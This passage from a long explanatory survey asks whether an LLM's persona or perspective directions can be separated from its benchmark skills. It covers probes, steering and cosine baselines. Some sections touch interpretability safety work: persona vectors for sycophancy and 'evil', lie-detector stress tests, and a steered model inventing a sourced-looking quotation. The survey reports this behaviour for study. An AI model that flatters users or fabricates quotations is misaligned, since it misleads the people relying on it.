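# Can a language model's perspective be separated from its capabilities?

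## What "perspective", "capability" and "separable" mean here

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text. The same model can answer a question as a neutral assistant, as a conservative politician or as Charles Darwin. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what such networks compute internally, have found patterns in a model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) that vary with the viewpoint, character or role it answers from. They do not yet know whether those patterns can be changed or removed without changing how well the model does on tests. This matters in practice because a developer who wants a model to stop flattering its users does not want it to get worse at arithmetic.

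Most of the evidence comes from open models (those whose weights anyone can download) with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Much of it concerns traits such as sycophancy (insincere flattery) rather than viewpoints in the everyday sense. Papers also use "persona", "perspective", "belief" and "independent" to mean different things, which makes their results hard to compare.

### Layers, the residual stream and directions

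Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described what happens to that vector next in terms that interpretability researchers now use routinely.

The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which move information from one token's vector to another's, followed by a block of artificial neurons (an MLP, or multilayer perceptron) that works on each token by itself. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each reads it through a linear projection, computes something and adds the result back in. The running total is the residual stream. After n layers it equals

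x_n = x_0 + o_1 + o_2 + … + o_n,

where x_0 is the token's starting vector and o_i is whatever layer i added. At the top of the stack the model converts the final total into a score for every possible next token.

Because the stream is a sum, an experimenter can add a vector at a middle layer, and every later layer will read the altered total. This technique is called activation steering. The stream also has no privileged coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, and rotating the matrices that read from it and write to it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to mean anything. If a property is represented in the stream, the natural place to look for it is a direction, which is a fixed combination of many coordinates.

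The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that properties correspond to directions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a direction for "furriness". If a layer's activation vector has a large projection onto that direction, the model is representing the input as very furry at that layer. (The projection of x onto a direction v of length one is the dot product x·v.) Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed a stronger version. As *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates it, moving along the direction for an attribute makes that attribute more likely and leaves causally unrelated attributes unchanged. Whether a model's perspective can be changed without affecting its capabilities is a large part of the question here, so the second half of that definition cannot be used as a premise.

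The architecture gives some reason to think perspective and capability can be separated, and some reason to doubt it. Attention heads work in small subspaces, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, and two heads can easily write to parts of the residual stream that do not overlap. But the stream has limited room. One MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about a hundred neurons have written to the stream for each of its dimensions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the smallest example of the problem this causes. Three independent concepts need three mutually perpendicular directions. In a plane, three directions cannot all be perpendicular to each other, so pushing on one concept moves another.

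### What counts as a perspective

A perspective representation is a pattern in a model's activations that varies with the viewpoint, character or role from which the model answers. The term does not imply that the model has experiences. It covers several properties that papers tend not to distinguish.

Political viewpoint is the sense of "perspective" closest to the everyday one. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) prompted three models of about 7 billion parameters (Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b) to write as particular US lawmakers. They then looked for attention heads whose activations linearly predict each lawmaker's DW-NOMINATE score, a standard measure of ideology. To do this they used probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions trained to read a property from activations. The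 same probes predicted the slant of news outlets when the models imitated those outlets.

Perspective can also mean the beliefs of a simulated person, that is, which factual claims the character would accept. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play ten historical figures and five generic characters of the same eras. For each character, they compared false claims the person would have endorsed, such as that a luminiferous aether carries light, with false claims on matched topics that the person would have rejected. Since both kinds of claim are false, a truth probe that scores them differently is detecting something about the character.

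Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) covers character traits, chiefly "evil", sycophancy and a propensity to hallucinate (make up facts), in Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers find each trait's vector by contrastive extraction, which means subtracting average activations without the trait from average activations with it. A trait of this kind need not come with a viewpoint, despite the word "persona". For example, a thoroughly sycophantic model agrees with whoever is typing, so its expressed politics change with the user.

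Another perspective is that of the default assistant, the role the model plays when nobody asks for a different one. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as the stance that this assistant consistently states when it has no incentive to lie, and checks consistency by sampling five answers to each question. Role-play that contradicts this stance therefore counts as lying. The procedure also discards every question that the assistant gets wrong. On the remaining questions, the assistant's answer always matches the truth, so a probe that works on them could be detecting either one.

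The model's assessment of its own ability is an unusual case. *No Answer Needed* (2025) reports a direction in the model's activations that predicts, before the model has produced a word, whether it will answer a question correctly. This can look like a kind of self-perspective because it is information about the model itself, but it functions as a forecast of performance, and changing the forecast need not change the performance. A single direction does not always capture the signal well. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe on GPT-OSS-20B set to high reasoning effort predicted success with an AUROC of only 0.64 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect), while a small neural network using the same activations reached 0.76.

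A result about one of these properties may not hold for another. Each study builds its direction from a particular contrast between examples, and there is no obvious reason to expect a direction found by contrasting flattering with frank replies to behave like one found by contrasting Democrats with Republicans. Findings differ even within role-play. Sturgeon and colleagues report that prompting a model to play a historical character changes what it states but changes its internal truth readings little. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B one-sentence instructions to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. Fixed truth probes classified the same controversial statements differently under the two personas, though they mostly remained accurate on uncontroversial facts. The two studies used different models and different kinds of statements,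 with obsolete science in the first and partisan disputes in the second.

The two approaches to personas also differ on what a perspective is. Anthropic treats a trait as a vector that one can add or subtract. Kozlowski and colleagues treat the persona as a context that changes how other concepts relate to each other. They placed 9,493 common words on a liberal–conservative axis and a good–bad axis. With no system prompt, positions on the two axes were unrelated (a correlation of 0.02). Under the liberal persona, words nearer "liberal" were also nearer "good" (0.75), while under the conservative persona, words nearer "conservative" were nearer "good" (0.79). If adopting a perspective works this way, subtracting a single vector may not undo it, and there may be no single angle between perspective and skill.

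Some tasks test the ability to handle a perspective. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) describes false-belief tests, in which the participant has to predict how a character will act on a mistaken belief that the participant does not share. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an experiment in which researchers used stories of this type to train probes on attention heads of Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Steering the models along the probes' directions changed their scores on such tests, including tasks other than the one used to train the probe. Since these tests measure how well a model handles perspectives, the changed scores shouldn't count as damage to an unrelated ability.

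### What counts as a capability

Capability means how well a model performs tasks with checkable answers, as measured by a named benchmark. The name of the benchmark matters because skills do not appear to share one pattern inside the model. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) extracted directions that separate correct from incorrect answers on three tests, covering science reasoning, high-school biology and common misconceptions, in five models of up to 8 billion parameters. The cosine between two directions is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. No pair exceeded 0.31, and most were below 0.17 in size. An intervention that is perpendicular to "correctness" on one test could therefore still lie along it on another. (These directions track whether an answer is right, which is close to skill but not quite the same as the machinery that produces right answers.)

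Three measures recur in the experiments. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to abstract algebra, and guessing scores 25%. GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic word problems, each of which takes several steps and has one number as its answer. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to each token, so a perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

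A model's perplexity on modern web text will tend to rise when it starts writing like a Victorian naturalist, because such a writer would not produce that text. A change of perspective can also lower scores on benchmarks that, unlike perplexity, have answer keys. Sturgeon and colleagues note that a model playing Darwin in 1882 denies all knowledge of DNA. That model should score lower on the genetics questions in MMLU, even though its knowledge of genetics has not been erased. A lower score under a changed perspective can mean that the model has lost an ability or that it is staying in character, and the score alone doesn't show which.

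### Four claims that "separable" can make

When researchers call two properties separable, or disentangled, or independent, they may be making any of four claims. Different observations bear on each.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate readout: one can read the perspective on its own | A perspective probe stays accurate when task success varies independently of the viewpoint | The probe fails once viewpoint and success no longer go together in the examples |
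| Geometric separation: the directions or subspaces are close to orthogonal | Cosines near zero, under a stated inner product (a rule for measuring angles) | Clear overlap under that inner product |
| Causal separation: changing the perspective leaves the capability alone | An intervention shifts the viewpoint, and benchmark scores stay within a margin fixed in advance | Scores move beyond the margin |
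| Component separation: the two depend on different heads, neurons or weights | Disabling the parts behind the viewpoint spares the task, and disabling the parts behind the task spares the viewpoint (a double dissociation) | Disabling the same parts harms both |

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, explain why evidence for one claim does not carry over to a stronger one. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which ranks associations lowest, then interventions, then counterfactuals about individual cases. Their running example is a model refusing harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations, a researcher can conclude that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it, because an earlier layer could encode something else that drives both the activations and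 the behaviour. If she alters the activations and refusals change, she has shown that this intervention works under the conditions she tested, but not that she has found *the* mechanism.

Nobody can recover two properties separately from data in which they always change together. If every "expert" persona in a dataset answers correctly and every "novice" persona answers wrongly, a probe for the expert viewpoint will be the same as a probe for correctness, however the model is organised internally.

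Reading and steering a single property can also involve different directions. *Parasite Features* (2026) distinguishes directions that discriminate inputs, for instance by whether a noun is singular or plural, from directions that steer outputs, for instance by changing the number of a verb. One direction may do both, but a model can also have a direction that changes the verb without discriminating between inputs. A viewpoint probe may therefore find a direction that has little effect on outputs when used for steering.

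### A toy example

In a hypothetical example, a state has two perpendicular coordinates, p for perspective and c for skill, with p = 0 and c = 2. A probe can read either coordinate perfectly.

If the model's output equals c, changing p from 0 to 1 leaves the output at 2, and all the claims are true at once.

If the output is instead c(1 + p), with c = 2, moving p from 0 to 1 doubles the output from 2 to 4. The directions are still orthogonal and the probes are just as good, but causal separation is lost because a later step in the computation multiplies the coordinates together. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) states that two features can change independently only if the dot product of their directions is zero. That is correct if "feature" means the projection onto a direction, but a zero dot product does not ensure that the output stays the same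 when p changes.

The second model also shows how a removal test can mislead. If the perspective coordinate p is already 0, setting it to zero changes nothing. An experimenter who tried this might report that skill does not depend on perspective, even though adding 1 to p would double the output.

Separation can also fail when the capability and perspective coordinates don't interact. Suppose the output is c + p, where c is capability and p is perspective. Moving p from 0 to 1 adds exactly 1 whatever the value of c, so changing the perspective still changes the output.

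Orthogonality isn't necessary either. Let the state be (x, y), where x records the viewpoint and the output is y − x. Suppose that changing the viewpoint adds (1, 1) and improving the skill adds (0, 1). These vectors overlap substantially, with a cosine of about 0.71. But adding (1, 1) leaves y − x unchanged, and adding (0, 1) leaves x unchanged, so the two are causally separate in both directions. In the coordinates (x, y − x), the same vectors become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular.

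This is why a claim about angles has to specify an inner product. Park and his colleagues proposed a "causal" inner product, under which concepts that do not interfere logically should be orthogonal. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. The ordinary cosine that most experiments report is one choice among several.

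### The same gaps in real networks

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found something very similar to the c + p case in two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain, and used sparse autoencoders, which re-express an activation vector as a long list of features with only a few active at a time. By the usual correlational measures, the features looked well separated, and most tracked only one concept.

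The researchers then turned up the feature most correlated with each concept and measured how far every concept moved at the model's final layer. Their selectivity score divides the change in the target concept by the sum of the changes in all the others. Average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 depending on the model and the autoencoder, so the side effects typically added up to more than the intended effect. When they turned up two features together, the result was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects (an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match). Steering was therefore unselective even though the features barely interacted.

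The experiment cannot show whether perspective and capability are separable, because tense is not a perspective and none of the concepts tested is a benchmark skill. It does show that neither clean features nor an absence of interaction is enough to infer causal separation. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) likewise measures the cosine between two behaviour directions separately from the effect that steering one behaviour has on the other, and tests whether the cosine predicts the effect.

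### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a different claim

The AI safety literature also uses "orthogonal" in another sense. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals can be. He treats intelligence and final goals as the axes of a graph on which each point is a possible agent. He allows for some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might be unable to have complex motivations, and a mind that could modify itself and badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He says in a footnote that the thesis is about logical possibility and does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence a chosen goal.

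Angles between vectors in a particular network provide little evidence about Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Even if every attempt to shift the political viewpoint of Llama 3.1 8B ruined its arithmetic, an agent with the new viewpoint and good arithmetic could still exist, and a different training run might well produce one. Nor would a cosine of zero between two vectors in that model be evidence about which goals a superintelligence could have. The thesis also concerns different properties. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean general skill at prediction, planning and means–ends reasoning, not a score on MMLU, and a model that answers as Darwin for one prompt has taken on a role without necessarily acquiring a final goal.

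## How a perspective is found in a model's activations

Researchers find perspective directions mainly by subtracting one set of average activations from another or by training a probe. Both methods need labelled examples, so the direction depends on the examples as well as on the model.

### Contrastive extraction

Contrastive extraction starts from pairs of texts that differ, ideally, only in the property of interest. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, used multiple-choice questions, each with one answer that fits a given persona and one that does not. The researcher runs the model on the question with the fitting answer and records the residual stream at a chosen layer and a chosen token, usually the last. (Each token's vector can draw only on the tokens before it, so the last one is the only one that can reflect the whole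 text.) She then does the same with the other answer. With n pairs, the direction at that layer is

v = (1/n) Σ (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻),

where h_i⁺ and h_i⁻ are the two activation vectors for pair i. This equals the mean of all the h⁺ minus the mean of all the h⁻, so the usual name for v is the difference of means.

The pairs can also be words or statements instead of questions and answers. Kozlowski and colleagues built each semantic axis from ten pairs of opposed words. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) pairs left-wing with right-wing statements. One of its three methods replaces the average with the first principal component, the direction that accounts for the most variation across pairs.

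The subtraction cancels whatever the two members of a pair share, and random variation between pairs shrinks as n grows. But any systematic difference besides perspective remains in v. If every liberal statement in a dataset is about healthcare and every conservative one is about the border, v will point partly from the border to healthcare, and adding more pairs of the same kind won't fix this.

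### Linear probes

A probe learns its direction by trying to predict the label. For a two-way label such as party, the usual choice is logistic regression, which finds weights w and a constant b that turn w·h + b into a probability. For a numerical score y, researchers often use ridge regression, which picks the weights θ that minimise

Σ (y_i − θ·x_i)² + λ‖θ‖²,

where x_i is the activation vector for example i. The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its training examples. The researcher then tests the probe on examples it has not seen, and the fitted weights serve as the direction.

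A logistic probe and the difference of means can perform very differently on the same data. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. At layer 18, a logistic probe separated Republican from Democratic tweets with an AUROC of 0.945, while the difference of means reached 0.715. Tam reads the gap as a sign that partisanship takes up more than one dimension.

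Party may take up more than one dimension, but the gap between the two methods can arise even if it takes up only one. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, (s + t, t), where s is +1 for a Republican and −1 for a Democrat, and t is a large number that depends on the tweet's topic. If both parties tweet about the same topics equally often, their mean activations differ by (2, 0). Projecting onto that direction gives s + t, which depends mostly on the topic. A probe can learn the weights (1, −1), which subtract t and recover s exactly. The two methods therefore give directions 45 degrees apart. The difference in means is worse for reading party, but it is the correct direction for steering, because turning a Democrat into a Republican in this model means adding (2, 0).

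### Reading the ideology of lawmakers

Kim and colleagues trained their probes on the outputs of single attention heads rather than on the residual stream. Each of their three models has 32 layers of 32 heads, so they trained 1,024 probes per model.

The researchers asked the model to generate a statement by each of the 552 politicians associated with the 116th Congress, including the President. They started each reply for the model with words like "In 2019, Elizabeth Warren said that", and recorded every head's activation before the model added anything. They then fitted probes to predict the first dimension of each politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists estimate from roll-call votes and which runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). They fitted each probe on half of the politicians, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

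| Correlation | Llama-2-7b-chat | Mistral-7b-instruct | Vicuna-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single head | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.861 |
| Best head with a non-linear probe | 0.855 | 0.838 | 0.872 |
| Average of the 32 best heads | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.885 |
| Best head, scores shuffled among politicians | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.156 |
| Slant of news outlets, no retraining | 0.798 | 0.764 | 0.720 |
| Steering strength against rated slant of essays | 0.607 | 0.396 | 0.381 |

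Many heads in layers 10 to 20 reached about 0.8. Small neural networks barely outperformed linear probes, which supports the idea that the heads encode ideology linearly.

The probes also worked on material they were not trained on. The news-outlet figures in the table compare the probes' predictions for 400 US outlets with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, whose politically balanced panels score articles. The results were mixed abroad. For 411 political parties around the world, the Llama-2 probes' predictions had a correlation of 0.531 with a standard left–right score. The correlation was above 0.9 in New Zealand and Australia, and negative in some other countries.

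To steer the models, Kim and colleagues added ασθ to a head's activation at every token the model generated, where θ is the probe's weight vector, σ is the standard deviation of that head's activations, and α sets the strength. They steered 16 to 96 heads at a time, with α from −30 to 30, and had the models write 1,134 short essays on nine issues such as abortion and gun control. They first checked GPT-4o's ratings of slant on a sample of 21 essays, where they closely matched the average of ten human raters. GPT-4o then rated every essay. Higher α made the essays more conservative in all three models, though much more consistently in Llama-2 than in the other two. Steering also worked on two events that happened after Llama-2's training data ends, a nuclear energy law and the 2023 car workers' strike, when the prompt supplied the facts.

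The researchers did not measure capability. The closest they came was having GPT-4o judge whether the essays were coherent and comprehensive. With α beyond ±30, fewer than 40% passed, and one Mistral essay broke down into repeating "or are not able to work". Some text within the accepted range was also odd. At α = 20, Llama-2 wrote that everyone should be able to marry a person of their choice, and then that marriage should be between a man and a woman. Its opinion on the car workers' strike shrank from a paragraph to one sentence. Neither example shows whether the model kept abilities such as arithmetic.

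### What the probe may be reading instead

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels, since a probe that can predict randomly assigned scores is overfitting. Kim and colleagues' best result with shuffled labels was about 0.15, far below the 0.85 they got with the real scores. It is above zero presumably because it is the best of 1,024 heads. They also tried to predict sin(10y), a scrambled version of the score, and the best heads reached about 0.55. They count this as poor performance, which is what we would expect if the heads encode ideology linearly. It is still well above the shuffled baseline, perhaps because the scrambled score retains some information about party. For instance, a Democrat at −0.4 gets a scrambled score of 0.76, and a Republican at 0.5 gets −0.96.

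Party is also a problem for the main result. In a Congress split evenly between two parties, with every Republican to the right of every Democrat, a probe that detected only each politician's party would get a rank correlation of √3/2, or about 0.87. The reported correlations are therefore compatible with a probe that captures little about differences within a party.

A control task keeps the inputs similar but removes the part that should matter. Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment on Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and matched Kim and colleagues' correlation of 0.854 for Llama 2. Nourji then had the models reverse the letters of each politician's name, a task with no political content and no viewpoint to adopt. The politicians' ideology could still be read from the activations, with correlations of 0.77, 0.68 and 0.69 for the best heads,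 compared with 0.85, 0.88 and 0.83 under the original prompt. Much of the signal therefore comes from what the model associates with a name, and a model could have that knowledge about a politician without answering as that politician.

The political prompt does seem to add something. Nourji trained new probes on members of the European Parliament and found that largely the same heads were good at predicting American and European ideology (the rankings correlated at 0.85 to 0.92). The rankings from the name-reversal task matched less well, at 0.48 to 0.62. The European probes were much less accurate (0.42 to 0.67) than probes for American politicians of the same years (0.80 or more), possibly because members of the European Parliament appear less often in English training text. If so, the accuracy of a viewpoint probe partly measures how much the model has learned about the people in the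 dataset.

Wording and topic are harder to rule out as explanations when the model reads real text. Republican and Democratic politicians tweet about different things, in different vocabularies, and Tam's probe could be using any of these differences. Steering the model along the probe's direction gives some idea of what the probe picked up. Tam tried this on 150 prompts, adding vectors 15–30% as long as the activation. The stance flipped on some prompts, but only the register changed on others. For "Repealing Obamacare would", both directions produced opposition to repeal, attributed to a Democratic senator when steering left and to medical associations when steering right. Even the weakest steering produced a quotation from a Republican congressman, with a cost estimate, and Tam could find no source for the quotation. So the direction includes partisan habits of citation as well as partisan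 opinion. Invented quotations are also factual errors, which a measure of slant alone would miss.

Answer format causes a similar problem in multiple-choice datasets. If the answer that fits the persona is always option A, the activations at the last token will differ by letter as well as by persona, and the difference of means will include both differences. Swapping the letters in half of the questions removes this confound.

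The best protection against all of these problems is to test the direction on topics and tasks that weren't used to find it. Kim and colleagues ran one such test using news outlets. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) steered with directions that predict DW-NOMINATE scores and found that they transferred well to detecting political bias but less well to simulating how people vote. Zhang suggests that models encode ideology in several partly separate structures. If so, the political direction that researchers find depends on the dataset they use.

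### Where personas diverge

In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) asked which layers separate personas best. They used 14 sets of model-written first-person statements, covering five personality traits, five ethical positions and four political views. Each set had at least 300 statements that fit the persona and 300 that did not. The researchers ran the statements through Llama 3 8B, Granite 7B and Mistral 7B and compared the two groups' last-token activations at each layer. They did not tell the models to adopt any viewpoint, so the study concerns how models represent statements of a viewpoint.

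In all three models the groups were furthest apart in roughly the final third of the layers, though this pattern is sharper on some measures than others. For the personality traits in Llama 3, the distance between group centres rose from about 0.4 at layer 1 to about 27 at layer 31. But residual-stream vectors usually get longer with depth, which increases all distances. The silhouette score, which is near 0 for overlapping groups and 1 for perfectly separate ones, does not depend on vector length. It was already between 0.50 and 0.64 at layer 1, and rose to about 0.8. Much of the separation was therefore present almost from the start, and the most likely cause that early is wording, since "I enjoy social events" and "I am quiet" contain different words before the model has computed anything about extraversion.

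Kim and colleagues found ideology mostly in the middle layers, but this need not conflict with Cintas and colleagues' result, because a head's output is what one component adds at one layer, while the residual stream accumulates what earlier layers have added. Tam's probes on the residual stream show this accumulation. They were near chance in the earliest layers, passed an AUROC of 0.92 by layer 14 of 32, and stayed there.

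A perspective can be easy to read in a layer where steering does little to change it. One of Llama-2's ten most predictive attention heads is in layer 26, with a correlation of 0.84. But when Kim and colleagues steered only layers 22 to 32, steering strength had almost no correlation with slant (−0.02), compared with 0.54 when they steered layers 1 to 21.

Cintas and colleagues also searched Llama 3's last layer for the coordinates that respond most unusually to each persona. All five ethical positions, which include utilitarianism and moral nihilism, shared 719 of the 4,096 coordinates (about 18%), while all four political views shared 386 (about 9%). Each political view had 84 to 227 coordinates that it shared with no other political view, and each ethical position had 15 to 57 that it shared with no other ethical position. The researchers conclude that political views occupy more distinct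 regions and that ethical ones overlap.

This is weaker evidence of separation than it sounds. The rotation argument of Elhage and colleagues implies that the coordinates of the residual stream have no special status, and two directions can be perpendicular while using the same coordinates, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) do. The method also didn't distinguish all the political views well. Its precision was only 0.57 when picking out liberal statements from those of the other three political views, though it reached 0.97 for statements against LGBTQ rights. The study included no interventions, so it didn't test whether the distinct coordinates affect the model's output.

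### Why some directions are better than others

Steering works well for some traits and hardly at all for others, and part of the reason is that some directions are better estimated. Bhattarai and Alhanai measured this with a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = ‖v‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻),

where v is the difference of means and Tr Σ⁺ and Tr Σ⁻ are the total variances of the activations within each group. The ratio is high when the group means are far apart compared with the scatter inside the groups.

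The SNR should matter because it affects how accurately the difference of means estimates the true direction. If a researcher draws n independent examples for each group, the expected squared error in the difference of means is (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)/n, so the squared length of the true difference is n × SNR times the expected squared error. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all of the error is perpendicular to the true direction, so the cosine between the estimated and true directions is roughly 1/√(1 + 1/(n × SNR)). With 100 examples per group, an SNR of 0.1 gives a cosine of about 0.95. An SNR of 0.01 gives about 0.71, which means that about half of the estimated vector's squared length is noise.

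Bhattarai and Alhanai tested the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) on six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, using 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. They defined steerability as the slope of the line relating the steering vector's strength to the model's preference for the target answer over the alternative. Across datasets and layers, SNR correlated with steerability at r = 0.76, accounting for a little under 60% of the variance. The correlation was 0.74 when they controlled for either the dataset or the layer. In artificial data where they knew the true direction, SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the extracted vector matched that direction.

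*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found related predictors of reliable steering in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 datasets about behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences h_i⁺ − h_i⁻ for individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations separated well along the resulting vector. The thesis attributes failures to behaviours that no single direction approximates well, a problem that more examples would not fix. Seven prompt formats for the same behaviours gave vectors that pointed in noticeably different directions but steered about equally well. Each vector may combine a shared component with one specific to its format, or several directions may have the same effect.

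A direction can have a high SNR without representing the intended property. In Bhattarai and Alhanai's artificial data, the unwanted features varied randomly and independently of the label. But if all the liberal statements in a real dataset were about healthcare, the topic would help separate the groups and raise the SNR. The SNR detects random error but not confounding, so it can complement the controls but not replace them.

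### What successful readout implies about capability

These experiments do not show that a model's perspective can be read separately from its capability, which is the weakest of the four kinds of separation. Showing this would require task success to vary independently of viewpoint, but success does not vary at all in Kim and colleagues' data because there is no answer key for a senator's statement. A suitable test would have a model answer science questions as each of the 552 politicians, then check whether the ideology probe does equally well on right and wrong answers and whether a correctness probe does equally well on liberals and conservatives. The correctness probe would have to work under every persona, and it might not, since Kozlowski and colleagues found that the readings of fixed truth probes shifted when the prompted viewpoint changed.

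Passing that test would still not show that the model stores the two in different places. The ten attention heads that best predict ideology in Llama-2 are spread over six layers, and even the weakest of them reaches a correlation of 0.84. The viewpoint is therefore not stored in a single place, and a head's output of 128 numbers can also encode other properties that a task might need. Tam removed the partisan component at layer 18 and found that some completions still had a detectable lean, which suggests that a single direction does not hold all of the partisanship.

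Steering experiments change a model's activations rather than only reading them, but they usually measure the slant of an essay or a preference between two answers. Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that better-separated directions could steer more strongly and also do more harm to fluency or to performance on other tasks. They did not test for this harm.

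## What angles and subspaces show about separation

The easiest way to test separation is to measure the angle between a direction for a perspective and a direction for a skill, which requires no steering or benchmark runs. But two arbitrary directions in a model's activation space are usually close to perpendicular anyway, and the angle depends on the choice of inner product. Researchers have measured angles between personality traits, and between states such as perceived risk and self-assessed ability. The studies with the strongest claims about separation include no measurement of the angle between a perspective and a benchmark skill.

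### Cosines, principal angles and overlap

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Adding a steering vector of length a along u changes the projection onto v by a × cos(u, v). With a cosine of 0.1, a steering vector of length 20 changes the projection onto v by 2. Whether 2 is a large change depends on how much that projection normally varies, which the cosine does not measure. In practice, cosines only weakly predict the side effects of steering.

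A property may need more than one direction. Correctness is an example, since the directions for science reasoning, biology and common misconceptions barely overlap. In that case the researcher compares subspaces, using principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle available among vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. To compute them, the researcher puts perpendicular unit vectors that span each subspace into the columns of two matrices, Q₁ and Q₂. The singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂ are the cosines of the principal angles. For two subspaces of k dimensions, a common summary is the mean squared cosine,

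overlap = (1/k) Σ cos²θ_i,

which is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if every vector in one is perpendicular to every vector in the other.

One angle is not enough to tell whether two subspaces are separate. A floor and a wall are perpendicular, but a vector along the line where they meet lies in both. Their principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees, and their overlap is 0.5. If the floor stood for perspective and the wall for skill, a change of perspective along that line would also lie entirely within the skill subspace.

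### How orthogonal random directions are

In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. Many models of 7 or 8 billion parameters have a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.016 and a mean absolute cosine of about 0.012, or an angle of 89.3 degrees. A cosine of 0.01 between a political direction and an arithmetic direction is therefore what we would expect from two random directions.

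For two random k-dimensional subspaces, the overlap averages k/d, which is 0.024 when k = 100 and d = 4,096. The largest principal cosine is higher, about 0.31, because it measures only the best-aligned pair of vectors, one from each subspace. A smallest angle of about 72 degrees between two 100-dimensional subspaces is therefore what we would expect by chance.

These baselines assume that every direction is equally likely, but activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions the variation really uses:

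PR = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²,

where λ_i is the variance along the i-th principal component. It equals d if the variance is spread evenly and 1 if it all lies along one line. Suppose a researcher splits a set of prompts into two groups at random, takes the difference of means, and then does the same with another random split. The typical (root-mean-square) cosine between these two meaningless directions is roughly 1/√PR. Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence is Not Competence*, measured participation ratios of about 34 and 44 for activations at the end of a problem prompt, which would put typical cosines at 0.15 to 0.17, about ten times the figure for uniformly random directions. A better baseline than either formula is to shuffle the labels, extract the directions again and see what cosines come out.

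The choice of baseline affects how we read earlier results. The largest cosine between correctness directions on different tests was 0.31. In 4,096 dimensions, that is 20 standard deviations from zero if all directions are equally likely, but only about two if typical cosines are 0.15 or more.

Noisy estimates also make properties look more separate than they are. In the earlier example with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.01 and 100 examples per group, the estimated direction had a cosine of about 0.71 with the true one. Two independent estimates of the *same* direction would have a cosine of only 0.5 with each other.

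*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained for six states that a prompt can put a model in, including whether it is writing for an expert or a child. In Llama-4-Scout, the probe for that state was right 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Although it had learned nothing useful, it was the most orthogonal of the six, with a cosine of 0.00 with each of the others.

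### Angles depend on the inner product

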